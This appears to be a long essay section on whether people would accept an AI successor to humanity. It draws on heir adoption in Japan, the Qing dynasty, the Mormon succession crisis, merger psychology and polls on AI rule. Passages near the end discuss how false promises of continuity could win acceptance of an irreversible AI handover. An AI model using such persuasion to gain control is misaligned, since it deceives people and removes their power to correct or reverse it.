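Adoption in Japan is mostly a way for a family to find an heir, while in most rich countries it is a way to find parents for a child. Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013) report in *Adoptive expectations* that Japan registered 80,790 adoptions in 2000 and that 98% of them were of adults.

Japanese heir adoption is usually a contract between consenting adults. The adoptee, normally a man, takes the family's name and swears allegiance to its ancestors in return for an inheritance, and he often marries one of its daughters. He must be at least a day younger than his new parents. The adoption provides a head for the *ie*, the household that continues across generations. Under the law of the Edo period (1603–1868), an *ie* had to pass whole to one man of the same family name, and a family without such a man could lose it to distant cousins or the state.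 Some families adopt because they have no son, others because they think their son would be a poor head of the household. Ethnographers have found that adopted sons displaced biological ones in roughly a quarter to a third of the families they studied.

In 1958 the head of the family that ran the carmaker Suzuki adopted Osamu Matsuda, a 28-year-old bank employee. Matsuda married a Suzuki daughter, took the family's name, joined the board five years later and became president in 1978. He was the fourth adopted heir to run the company. He later passed over his son in favour of a son-in-law, whom he described as "more capable".

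In these families the current head chooses the heir, mainly for ability, which he can observe for years before he hands over. His relatives may have doubts. One mother could "barely stand the pain" of knowing that her son would not succeed, though she accepted that merit should decide. A bride-to-be said that households needed adopted husbands but that these outsiders "can never be fully trusted". These doubts fade over the generations. A family head asked about his lineage will point to the ancestral tablets on the household altar and claim them all as his direct ancestors, having forgotten which ones were adopted.

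Mehrotra and colleagues followed 1,367 listed companies between 1962 and 2000. Their category of "non-blood heirs" combines adopted sons with sons-in-law whom the family had not adopted.

| Who ran the company | Average return on assets |
|---|---|
| Its founder | 7.12% |
| A non-blood heir | 5.81% |
| A blood heir | 4.57% |
| A salaried manager, with the founding family still a major shareholder | 3.75% |
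| Managers with no founding family involved | 4.24% |

After the researchers allowed for industry, year, size, age and debt, non-blood heirs still beat blood heirs by 0.56 percentage points. For adopted sons alone the gap was 0.62 points, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The researchers also compared each company before and after a change of leader, and found that return on assets improved by 2.23 points more under non-blood heirs than under blood heirs. This suggests that the heirs themselves made a difference, although only 42 of the 425 successions went to non-blood heirs.

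Time in office is somewhat better evidence than good profits that people accepted an heir as family. Non-blood heirs lasted 18.4 years on average and blood heirs 18.7, while salaried managers in family companies lasted 6.3. Mehrotra and colleagues infer that adopted heirs are far more secure than hired managers. Age probably explains some of the difference, since new leaders from the family were 52 on average and those from outside it were 61.

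The Japanese case shows that a recognised rite and proven ability can replace descent, but the rite works only among people who recognise it. An early Chinese legal code limited adoption to blood relatives, and the Japanese Confucian scholar Dazai Shundai (1680–1747) called his country's adoptions "barbarous". Descent also still mattered in Japan. All but two of the adopted heirs in the study married a daughter of the family, so any children of those marriages were the old head's grandchildren by blood. A company could give an AI system a 20-year trial, the same length of time Osamu Suzuki waited between his adoption and his presidency, but the AI could not continue the bloodline.

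### A foreign dynasty argues its case

The Manchus, a people from the lands north-east of China, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. Chinese political thinkers already believed that Heaven gave a ruling family its mandate and could transfer it to another family if the first ruled badly. The Manchus' critics doubted that the mandate could pass to foreigners. The scholar Lü Liuliang (1629–1683) distinguished sharply between the Hua, or Chinese, and the Yi, or barbarians. Decades after his death, his writings inspired Zeng Jing to plan a rebellion with one ally.

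The Yongzheng Emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, saw that Zeng was no serious threat and used him to make a public argument. He published Zeng's interrogation as a book, with a preamble he apparently wrote himself, and planned to require it for everyone who sought the lowest examination degree. Crossley (2012) translates and analyses the emperor's argument in *Dayi juemi lu 大義覺迷錄 and the Lost Yongzheng Philosophy of Identity*.

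The emperor first argued that Heaven favoured the Qing, because they had brought peace and prosperity after the previous dynasty, the Ming, had let bandits overrun the country. He then argued that a ruler's origin did not matter. The philosopher Mencius had described two model rulers of antiquity, Shun and King Wen, as men of the Eastern and Western Yi, and the emperor held that their origins had not harmed their virtue. In his view, people differed from beasts but not, in any way that mattered, from each other. Lü and Zeng believed that barbarians were no better than livestock, so he demanded that Zeng explain how livestock could now rule China.

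In Crossley's interpretation, the underlying argument was that the Manchus were fit to rule mainly because they had been transformed by moving to China and improved by education there. An AI successor that had learned from human writing could make almost the same argument. The argument would appeal to people who judge a group's identity by its valued traits, as many participants in the persistence experiments did, but not to anyone who shared Lü's view that some differences of origin are permanent.

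### Telling acceptance from submission

The emperor wrote that the people had "accepted and acknowledged our dynasty as their lord", but his evidence was questionable. Zeng wrote a confession titled "Why I have Returned to the Humane", and the emperor released him and gave him a job. The emperor also spent two years asking scholars to suggest a just punishment for Lü's family, and they generally agreed that Lü had been an ingrate and a liar.

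But these scholars knew how severely they could be punished for disagreeing. The sentence required officials to dismember the corpses of Lü and one of his sons, behead another son, and enslave Lü's grandsons over the age of 16 for life. Crossley calls the consultation a veiled literary inquisition, in which scholars proved their loyalty and sometimes exposed other writers to suspicion. In *They will know and fear the law*, Weimar (2024) likewise concludes from the emperor's preface to the Qing legal code that historians are right to call him an autocrat.

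People accept a successor if they would still regard it as rightful when they could safely say otherwise. They submit if they go along with it only because resisting is too dangerous or would harm them too much. The two can look identical in daily life, since people in both groups pay their taxes and praise the emperor. The difference shows in what people write privately, or in what they do once the ruler is weak. The emperor himself reckoned that Lü had written his slanders some eighty years earlier, and someone had preserved them. Anti-Manchu feeling later helped drive the revolution that ended the dynasty.

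Submission can also turn into acceptance. A student who memorised the emperor's argument for an examination might come to believe it, and his grandchildren might never think of the dynasty as foreign. This makes it hard to say how much the Qing's long rule depended on fear. We can't determine this from confessions and scholars' letters from the 1730s, and an opinion poll under an AI government that controlled the police and the schools would be no more reliable.

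The emperor's son, the Qianlong Emperor, had Zeng and his ally executed within months of coming to power, and ordered officials to collect and burn the book. An older explanation is that he disliked how freely his father had written about the imperial family's affairs. Crossley suggests that he disagreed with his father's argument. In 1783 Qianlong cited the same passage about Shun and King Wen to argue instead that the Manchus had a civilisation of their own, equal to China's, and no reason to take on anyone else's.

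The son's reversal suggests that it is risky to accept an outsider on the grounds that it has adopted the group's culture. People might accept an AI successor because it sincerely embraced human values, but a later version might decide that its own values were just as good.

### The rival heirs of Joseph Smith

The leading claimants to succeed Joseph Smith were all accepted as Mormons. Smith, who founded the church in 1830, was one of Weber's examples of charismatic authority. A mob killed him and his brother Hyrum in Illinois in June 1844. He left no agreed rule for choosing a successor. Mormon Stories' *Succession Crisis* reports that the historian D. Michael Quinn counted eight possible methods of succession, each with some basis in what Smith had said or done. The main claims rested on office, appointment, revelation and family ties to Smith.

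| Claimant | Ground of the claim | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Rigdon | Office and revelation | He was the last surviving member of the First Presidency, the church's highest body, and reported a vision |
| Brigham Young and the Twelve Apostles | Office and appointment | They said Smith had privately passed the burden of leadership to them that spring |
| James Strang | Appointment and revelation | He had a letter, supposedly from Smith, and said that angels had ordained him |
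| Joseph Smith III | Blood | He was Smith's eldest surviving son, but only 11 years old |

According to *Succession of Church President*, witnesses said that as early as 1834 Smith had ordained another man, David Whitmer, to succeed him.

Walker, in *Six Days in August*, describes how the members in Nauvoo, the church's headquarters, made their choice. On the morning of 8 August, Rigdon spoke for an hour and a half into a strong wind. Young then took over the meeting and called a formal assembly for that afternoon. Perhaps 6,000 people attended. Rigdon was too tired to speak again, so he asked a colleague to speak for him, but the colleague defended the Twelve. The members voted overwhelmingly for the Twelve. According to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Administrative Records, Volume 1, Part 2 Introduction*, one diarist called the vote unanimous, while another noticed a few disappointed people.

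Many Mormons later said that Young had looked or sounded like Smith that day, or that they had felt Smith's spirit rest on him. Walker mentions a collection of more than 100 such testimonies, 57 of them first-hand. The historian Richard Van Wagoner found no firm evidence from the time that anything mystical had happened. Walker thinks the accounts are hard to dismiss, but also reports that within a decade people were adding to their memories. Choosing to follow Young may have changed how his followers remembered the day. If so, they felt that Smith lived on in Young partly because they had already accepted Young as his successor.

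The members were also choosing between different versions of their religion. In his last years Smith had privately introduced new temple rites and polygamy, which most members knew little or nothing about. The Twelve were committed to these practices, but Rigdon seemed willing to return to earlier teachings.

The argument continued after the vote. *Debating Succession, March 1846* (Park and Jensen, 2012) examines a series of sermons in which John Page spoke for Strang and Orson Hyde for the Twelve. Page appealed to "the principle of 1830". He said Smith's published revelations called for a prophet at the head of the church and described the Twelve as a travelling council, so a church that they governed from Nauvoo was "a body without a head". He also tested the Twelve's plan to move west against Smith's revelations and judged it false. Hyde had similarly insisted on testing Rigdon's new revelation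 in 1844.

Park and Jensen conclude that Smith's teaching could have developed in several directions and that each side was defending something already in it. So loyalty to the founder could not settle the dispute. Doctrine was only one cause of the split. Page had missed the events that established the Twelve's authority, and he complained that his fellow apostles lived comfortably while he did not have enough.

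At least twelve separate groups formed over the next ten years or so, according to Jorgensen's *Dissent and Schism in the Early Church*. The largest followed Young to Utah. Joseph Smith III grew up to lead the Reorganized Church from 1860, and Strang's church still has about 130 members. Several of these churches regard themselves as the true continuation of the original. The Utah church, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, calls its rivals "break offs" in the title of its *Nineteenth Century Break Offs* (1979). The quarrel was still bitter in 1906, when missionaries from the Reorganized Church came to Utah and, as Smith (1909) complains, abused Young's memory.

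Most of this evidence comes from leaders and committed believers. Juvenile Instructor, a site about Mormon history, points out that historians can't easily say how the crisis affected the average member. An unknown number of members followed no one and stayed where they were.

Twelve churches can't all be the one church Smith led, but each can carry on part of it. Humanity could likewise have several AI successors, perhaps built by rival countries or companies. One might preserve a religious tradition and another the scientific one, and people who agreed that humanity should have an heir could still disagree about which successor it was.

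### Conditions for accepting a disputed heir

The three cases suggest that people are more likely to accept a disputed heir if they recognise the procedure that chose it, if the heir adopts the group's norms, if enough time passes, and if nobody has a closer claim.

A recognised procedure may matter most, because it can lead people to accept an heir even when someone else has a closer claim. The family had a biological son in 22 of the 42 Japanese successions that went to non-blood heirs. The Mormons voted on a successor, but they had never agreed that a vote would decide the matter, so the losers could appeal to something else Smith had said. Humanity has no procedure for naming an heir.

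Adopting a group's norms can help an outsider gain acceptance, but it can't settle a dispute between claimants who already share those norms, as the Mormon claimants did. How time affects acceptance depends on what people remember. Japanese families forgot that some of their ancestors were adopted, whereas Lü's writings preserved the objection to the Manchus.

The last condition would be hard for AI to meet, because humans still alive after a handover would have a closer claim to be humanity than any AI system. Replacing humans entirely would remove that rival claim, but it would also remove the people whose acceptance was in question.

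The three cases are weak evidence. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations, so they can't show which conditions matter. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because outsiders whom a family or country quickly threw out might have met the same conditions. Every heir was also human, so the cases don't show whether people would accept a machine in the same way.

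## Why members resist change and what reassures them

Members can resist a change to their group even when no outsider is taking over. In the 1980s the chipmaker Intel switched from memory chips, the product that had made its name, to microprocessors. Rotterdam School of Management (2013) recounts that employees felt they did not know who they were going to become. Andy Grove, one of the company's leaders, asked, "How could we give up our identity?"

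### How a change to the group threatens its members

A social identity is part of a member's sense of self, so changing what defines a group also changes something about its members. An engineer may think of herself as someone who makes the best memory chips in the world. If her company stops making them, she can no longer describe herself that way, even if she keeps her salary, desk and colleagues. If she resists the change, she is partly defending her idea of who she is. A new payroll system would hardly bother her, because she doesn't see payroll as part of what defines the company.

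When a group's identity is broken, its members can lose more than a description of themselves. Rotterdam School of Management explains that organisations reduce employees' uncertainty by giving them a shared idea of what to think, feel and do. Smeekes, McKeown and Psaltis (2017) point out in *Endorsing Narratives Under Threat* that a group can also make death less frightening for its members if it will outlast them.

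People also resist change for practical reasons. Mergers and reorganisations often bring redundancies and unfamiliar bosses, so an employee who objects to "losing who we are" may mainly fear losing a job. Evidence for the identity explanation is stronger when a study can separate concerns about identity from these practical ones.

### Regiments with a long history

Jetten and Hutchison (2011), in *When groups have a lot to lose*, studied a planned merger of Scottish army regiments, some of them centuries old. Their first study covered 308 people associated with one regiment, the Black Watch, and their second covered 498 associated with various Scottish regiments. People who saw their regiment as more continuous through history were more opposed to the merger. They also expected a sharper break with the past, which statistically explained the link between perceived continuity and resistance.

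In the second study, people resisted less when they had some reassurance that the regiments could keep their names. A regiment could keep its name and still have new officers, a new structure and a new job, so the name alone would meet none of the criteria that people use in persistence experiments. Some people may have taken the name as a sign that the rest of the regiment would survive, while others may have settled for the best offer they were likely to get. An AI system that took over a government ministry could easily keep the ministry's name, crest and building. If people settle for these, they could accept a successor that had preserved little else.

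Jetten and Hutchison's result seems to conflict with Jetten and Wohl's experiment on English participants, in which a sense of continuity made people less worried about their country. Jetten and Wohl say that continuity between past and present gives people confidence in the group's future, so they feel less need to protect its identity. The two results are compatible if a long history reassures people while it seems likely to continue, but gives them more to lose once somebody proposes to end it. In that case, people who take humanity's continuity for granted might be relaxed about AI at first and then resist strongly if a handover became a definite plan.

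The regiment studies are weaker evidence about cause than the English experiment, because they measured people's sense of history instead of changing it. Some opponents of the merger may have started to stress their regiment's past because it was a good argument against merging.

### Loyalty that carries over

Laboratory experiments can remove the practical worries, such as fears about careers, that complicate real mergers. In *Continuing and Changing Group Identities*, van Leeuwen, van Knippenberg and Ellemers (2003) ran two experiments that merged minimal groups, the artificial kind that Tajfel invented. Participants who identified strongly with their original group also tended to identify with the merged one, and this link was stronger when they saw the merged group as continuing the original.

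This finding concerns how much loyalty carries over, which a simple equation can express:

identification with the merged group = baseline + (carry-over × identification with the old group)

As an invented example, suppose that Ana identified with her old group at 6 on a seven-point scale and Ben at 2. If the old group visibly survives in the merged one, each point of old identification might add 0.6 points of identification with the merged group, which would put Ana 2.4 points ahead of Ben. If the old group seems to have vanished, each point might add only 0.1, and she would be 0.4 points ahead. Continuity matters most for a group's keenest members because they have the most loyalty to transfer. Likewise, people who care deeply about humanity might transfer some of that feeling to a civilisation shared with AI, provided they could still recognise humanity in it.

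Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found a drawback. Participants who saw their old group as continuing favoured it more strongly over the group it had merged with. A hospital that brought in AI doctors might keep a separate human medical staff, with its own traditions, as reassurance. This could make the staff more attached to the hospital as a whole, but also more likely to side with one another against the AI. The groups in the experiments had existed only briefly, so the results don't show how large either effect would be in a group with a real history.

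### Why the dominant partner feels more continuity

When a large bank takes over a small one, the merged bank usually keeps the large bank's name, computer systems and most of its managers. The large bank's employees can carry on much as before, while the small bank's employees have to learn new procedures, answer to new people and explain to customers why the name has changed. As a result, only the large bank's employees have much reason to feel that their own bank still exists.

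van Knippenberg, van Knippenberg and Monden argue that people's sense of continuity after a merger depends on whether their own organisation dominates the other. They found support for this in two surveys of merged organisations. Identification before and after the merger went together more closely among members of the dominant organisation than among members of the dominated one. The partners' differences also mattered more to the dominated side, whose members identified less with the merged organisation when they thought the two partners were very unlike each other. For an employee of the small bank, each difference is something that will probably change. For an employee of the large bank, it is mostly a fact about the new colleagues.

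Humans are usually the dominant partner when an organisation adopts AI today. They choose the system, decide what it may do and can switch it off, and the organisation's customs mostly stay as they were. A handover would reverse this. If the pattern in the surveys holds, the differences between humans and AI would then matter much more to people than before. People who had worked happily beside AI for years might therefore feel a sudden loss of continuity, and their earlier contentment would be a poor guide to their reaction. But the surveys compared members of different organisations and did not follow one organisation as it lost its dominance, so they can't confirm this.

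People who feel that a change breaks with the past may still come to accept it if they think it was necessary. In *Is the merger necessary?*, Giessner (2011) examined how people's belief that a merger is necessary and their sense of continuity together affect how strongly they identify with the merged organisation. A government could similarly argue that AI rule is necessary, for example because the country would otherwise fall behind a rival. That might win over even people who see that the old order is ending.

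### When a group might disappear

Merged organisations at least have a place for their former members, but some groups fear that they will disappear completely, a prospect psychologists call *extinction threat*. Michael Wohl, Nyla Branscombe and Stephen Reysen argued in 2010 that extinction threat produces collective angst, which makes people want to strengthen their group. Researchers usually measure collective angst by asking people how anxious or secure they feel about the group's future. A small nation that feared for its language might open more schools that teach in it, or discourage its members from marrying outsiders.

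Smeekes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people defend their group when it is under threat, and they studied one form of this defence. They surveyed 268 people in Northern Ireland and 413 in Cyprus, two places where communities have fought over who should govern. Participants rated seven statements about threat from the other community. These included a claim that letting the other community decide political issues would leave their own with less say in running the country, and a worry that its members would claim more and more in future.

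Participants also said how much they agreed with each side's version of history. In the Protestant version, for example, the conflict in Northern Ireland started because Catholic Nationalists wanted a united Ireland. In the Catholic version, it started because Protestants discriminated against Catholics. Smeekes and colleagues conclude that people who feel threatened hold on to their own side's version because it helps them see their group as continuous. The pattern was the same for the majority and the minority in both places.

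Participants answered everything in one survey, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. The paper's abstract predicts that believing one's own side's history makes people feel more threatened, which strengthens their sense of continuity. In its conclusion, the threat comes first and leads people to embrace their side's history. Either order is plausible, and belief and threat could reinforce each other. The participants also volunteered in response to leaflets, social media or word of mouth, so they may have felt more strongly about the conflict than their neighbours.

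The statement about letting others decide political issues would describe a handover to AI almost exactly. The survey's findings suggest that people who felt threatened by a handover would hold on to a view of history that set humans apart, much as people who read about AI put more weight on traits they think it lacks. Feeling threatened would then strengthen their sense that humanity had always been one group, but make it harder for them to see AI as the next stage of its history. People might react differently if they did not see AI as a rival. Protestants and Catholics had lived through decades of violence, whereas many people will first know AI as a helpful assistant.

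### Leaders who say what will stay the same

If people resist change because they fear for the group's identity, a leader may reassure them by promising that this identity will survive. Psychologists call such leaders agents of continuity, as in the title of *Leaders as Agents of Continuity* (2008), a book chapter on resistance to collective change. *Demystifying Visionary Leadership* (Venus, 2013) argues that leaders can motivate people by assuring them that the group's most defining features will stay the same, whereas the usual advice to managers is to explain what is wrong with the present and how much better the future will be.

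When Charlotte Beers took over the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather, her plan for major changes promised that the agency's shared values and everyday practices "will remain constant". Rotterdam School of Management suggests that this promise helped employees accept the plan, but we can't tell from one company whether they would have accepted it anyway.

*Visions of change as visions of continuity* (Venus, Stam and Van Knippenberg, 2019) tested the idea in two studies. According to Drexel University's *Media Watch* (2018), the first surveyed 209 employees and their supervisors in organisations that had announced changes. Supervisors rated how much each employee's behaviour supported the change. Employees supported it more when their leaders had conveyed a vision of continuity, and the link was stronger among employees who felt uncertain at work.

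Supervisors' ratings of how well employees cooperate are better evidence than the employees' own reports. But supervisors may have been more reassuring towards employees they got on with, and may also have rated them more generously. An experiment can rule this out because the researchers decide who receives which message.

In the second study, 208 business students read about possible changes to their curriculum. Some read only a vision of the change, while others also read a message that the programme's identity would continue. Background information made the outcome seem fairly certain to some students and very uncertain to others.

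Drexel University reports that the results were similar to those of the first study, with students supporting the change when it came with a vision of continuity. Venus and colleagues had predicted that this message would increase support more among people who faced greater uncertainty, because they think people value continuity for making the future less uncertain. Both studies supported the prediction. Leaders may therefore gain less from promising continuity when people already know how a change will turn out. An earlier account of Venus's research, published by Rotterdam School of Management, covers four studies and also reports a stronger effect among people who were uncertain by disposition.

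A promise of continuity may also reassure people about their share of rewards, as well as about their identity. *Bridging the past or breaking from it* (Kukula, 2024) examined how employees react to diversity initiatives from which they do not expect to benefit. When leaders presented an initiative as continuous with the organisation's past, these employees still expected a fair share of rewards, even if the initiative took people's identities into account. That expectation made them more willing to support it. A second study, based on a written scenario, had the same result. Some of the employees in Venus's survey may likewise have taken a promise that the organisation would keep its identity to mean that they would still be promoted.

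An AI leader might find it harder to promise continuity convincingly. Beers was an outsider to Ogilvy & Mather, but she had spent her career in advertising, so her employees could suppose she understood what they valued. People might suspect an AI system of saying whatever would calm them. A trusted human could make the promise for the AI, and would probably be more persuasive if they seemed to embody the group.

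### When the reassurance is false

A promise that the group will stay the same can reduce resistance even if it is false. In the curriculum experiment, the researchers told only some of the students that the programme's identity would continue. Similarly, Jetten and Wohl told some English participants that their national history was continuous and others that it was broken. In both experiments, people reacted to what they were told about continuity, although the actual change or history was the same for everyone.

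A leader may not even need to lie, because members seldom agree completely on what is essential to their group. Rotterdam School of Management advises leaders to present a change as affecting only features that aren't central to the organisation, and calls effective leaders "entrepreneurs of identity". When Steve Jobs came back to Apple, he seems to have presented his changes as a return to the company's roots. Similarly, the researchers in the Iserlohn experiment changed which reforms seemed to destroy the school by telling people what the school was really about.

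Someone who wanted people to accept an AI successor could argue that humanity has always been about curiosity and the growth of knowledge, and that bodies and families were incidental. This would be hard to disprove, because humanity has no charter defining its purpose. People who believed it might see continuity in a future that others saw as the end of humanity. They would also be hearing it at a time of great uncertainty about AI, and the curriculum experiment suggests that promises of continuity are most persuasive when uncertainty is high.

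False reassurance can backfire. *Effects of expectations on reactions to merger* reports that a merger damaged employees' identification with their organisation, their mental health and their attitudes to work, and that the damage was worse when the merger had not met their expectations. Disappointed employees can complain, work less hard or leave, so leaders who will still need them next year have a reason to promise only what they can deliver.

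If people handed control to AI, they might later discover that it had not preserved what it promised to, but they might no longer be able to take control back. Nobody would be left to discover this if AI had replaced humanity. Acceptance based on a false promise may deserve little moral weight, but it could last long enough for an irreversible change to happen.

### Changes that members live through

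The soldiers, employees and students in these studies could all expect to be there after the change. A soldier from the Black Watch could join the merged regiment, wear its uniform and slowly grow attached to it. A handover to AI resembles a merger in this respect, because humans would go on living and could get used to AI rule or come to hate it. The findings on dominated partners are probably the most relevant for predicting which of these would happen.

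Replacement is much further from what these researchers studied. The closest research is on extinction threat, the fear that one's group will end. But people who fear for their language or nation can usually expect their grandchildren to live on in some other human group. People considering replacement could not expect that, and a leader trying to reassure them could promise only that other things they valued, such as music or science, would survive.

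## What surveys show about a future run by AI

Most Americans do not want AI to run the world. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that most respondents disliked these futures. Several questions concerned superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

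| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Fifty-nine percent of respondents reject life under superintelligent AI, and 45% want no such AI to exist. So at least 14% object to being ruled by it but don't oppose its existence. They might tolerate it as an adviser or a colleague.

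Some of the people who did not reject an AI-run world may have been unsure about it rather than in favour. On the question of a world without work, 20% were in favour and 15% were unsure. If 15% were also unsure about living under superintelligent AI, about 26% would accept it.

Teslo describes these answers as a rejection of AI "gone right", but respondents may not have imagined it going right. In an earlier Blue Rose survey, 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the firm for leading with that figure and burying a more balanced one, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose tested a political advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These are good reasons to be careful with the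 firm's figures, but they don't show that the later survey was slanted. The two findings ITIF contrasts are also compatible, since people can be hopeful about the AI they use and still not want a far more powerful one in charge.

Part of the objection is about work. Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid jobs. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most valued the dignity and purpose of a job and preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. Younger people were keener than most, but fewer than 30% of them welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead. A person who values work in this way might dislike an AI-run world no matter how human its rulers seemed. Teslo puts more weight on the loss of control.

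### Human control and the wording of polls

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

That is more than the 68% who told Blue Rose that humans should make all major decisions, but human control is a weaker demand than that. An AI system that set interest rates would be making major decisions, but it would still be under human control if an elected government could overrule it. Some people might let AI run day-to-day government if humans kept a veto, which would not be a full handover.

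About half of the AP-NORC respondents considered it highly important to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. A government that defended AI rule as necessary to keep up with a rival would therefore be appealing to a goal that many voters do not consider highly important.

Americans are wary of handing over smaller decisions too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. So for each of these matters, at least six in ten adults have used AI but would not let it decide alone.

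Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers a lot. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which the share who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted it slowed or stopped, ranged from 55% to 77%. CBS News and YouGov got the lowest figure when they simply asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI development. About a week later, Quinnipiac University got the highest with a question that included the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated". The mention of safety probably explains some of the 22-point gap. Answers to a question about AI rule might change just as much if the question added that the AI had proved safe or shared human values.

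Survey results also depend on whether people can choose a middle option. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. In the Pew Research Center's survey, which offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The wording changed the size of the majority, but all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

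Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, not panels that anyone can join. In one such open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. An earlier report by Blue Rose Research (2026) drew on "online web panels". If people can sign themselves up for those panels, Blue Rose's exact percentages deserve less trust than Pew's. It is easier to believe that most people dislike the idea of AI in charge, since that fits the results from better samples.

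### Bans, respect and rights

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has tracked American opinion since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey's best-known results come from one wave in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. But 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it.

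If the same people answered the questions about respect and about a ban on sentient AI, at least 40% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think it wrong to mistreat a being that feels and also wrong, or unwise, to create one. Between 2021 and 2023, people became more concerned about AI welfare and also felt more threatened by AI.

*Attitudes toward artificial general intelligence* reports that American adults mostly disagreed that an artificial general intelligence should have the same rights as a human being, and disagreed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021. Support for equal rights therefore fell while moral concern for AI was rising. This fits the experiments on the fictional assistant Corion, in which people could care about how AI is treated and still find it alarming.

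Support for AI rights may depend on which AI people have in mind. In Blue Rose's survey, 72% of respondents opposed legal rights for AI, so at most 28% can have supported them. In AIMS, which asked about sentient AI, 38% did. Opinion may also have hardened against AI rights since 2023, and the two surveys aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The AIMS figures on bans are now three years old. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) uses a newer wave, from 2024, to compare a nationally representative sample with volunteers from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The volunteers' attitudes differed substantially from those of the representative sample, even though the volunteers closely matched the census on age and sex.

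More recent polls suggest that support for a ban has lasted. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, backed a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligent AI. The question covered both measures, so some of those voters may have wanted only the pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

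The survey that comes closest to asking about replacement is from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It asked 2,000 American adults to rate possible reasons for not developing such AI. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons, and adds that the most popular ones all concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement or the concentration of power. These ratings don't show whether participants saw AI as humanity's heir, because people who fear being replaced may simply not want to die or become useless, even if they regard their replacement as an heir.

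### Opinion outside the United States

Surveys outside the United States have mostly asked about AI in general, so it is uncertain whether people in other countries would reject AI rule as firmly as Americans do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a more positive picture worldwide. The share of people who said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though anxiety rose too. However, someone can benefit from an AI product, such as a translation app, and still oppose AI rule.

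British opinion looks closer to American opinion. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* describes a survey that included a representative sample of 2,000 people and found widespread fear about jobs and society. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that only 30% of men and 18% of women considered AI positive for humanity. Among university students, about 6 in 10 men and 4 in 10 women did. Opposition to AI may weaken over generations if students keep this view as they age, but they may also differ from others their age.

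National differences could be larger on questions of identity. In the ship of Theseus experiment, Italians strongly favoured the repaired boat, while Mongolians split evenly. Poll answers on whether an AI civilisation would still be humanity might vary as much between countries.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Polls about AI rule concern a world in which humans still exist. Knowing how bad people think human extinction would be, and why, helps in judging what they would think of replacement. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 183 Americans for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and 78% said that extinction would be bad. Participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.01 on a seven-point scale. Those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51).

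The researchers then borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe happens.
- B: a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked these people which step was worse, A to B or B to C. If only deaths matter, the step from A to B is four times as bad, because it kills 80% of people and the next step kills the remaining 20%. But if the loss of humanity's whole future matters most, the step from B to C could be far worse, because humanity can recover from B. Schubert and colleagues say that people who chose the step from B to C find extinction "uniquely bad".

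The study tested five versions of the story. In one, zebras died instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. Among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, the table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

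| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put preventing existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Sterility | 46.6 | 28.8 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Very good future | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

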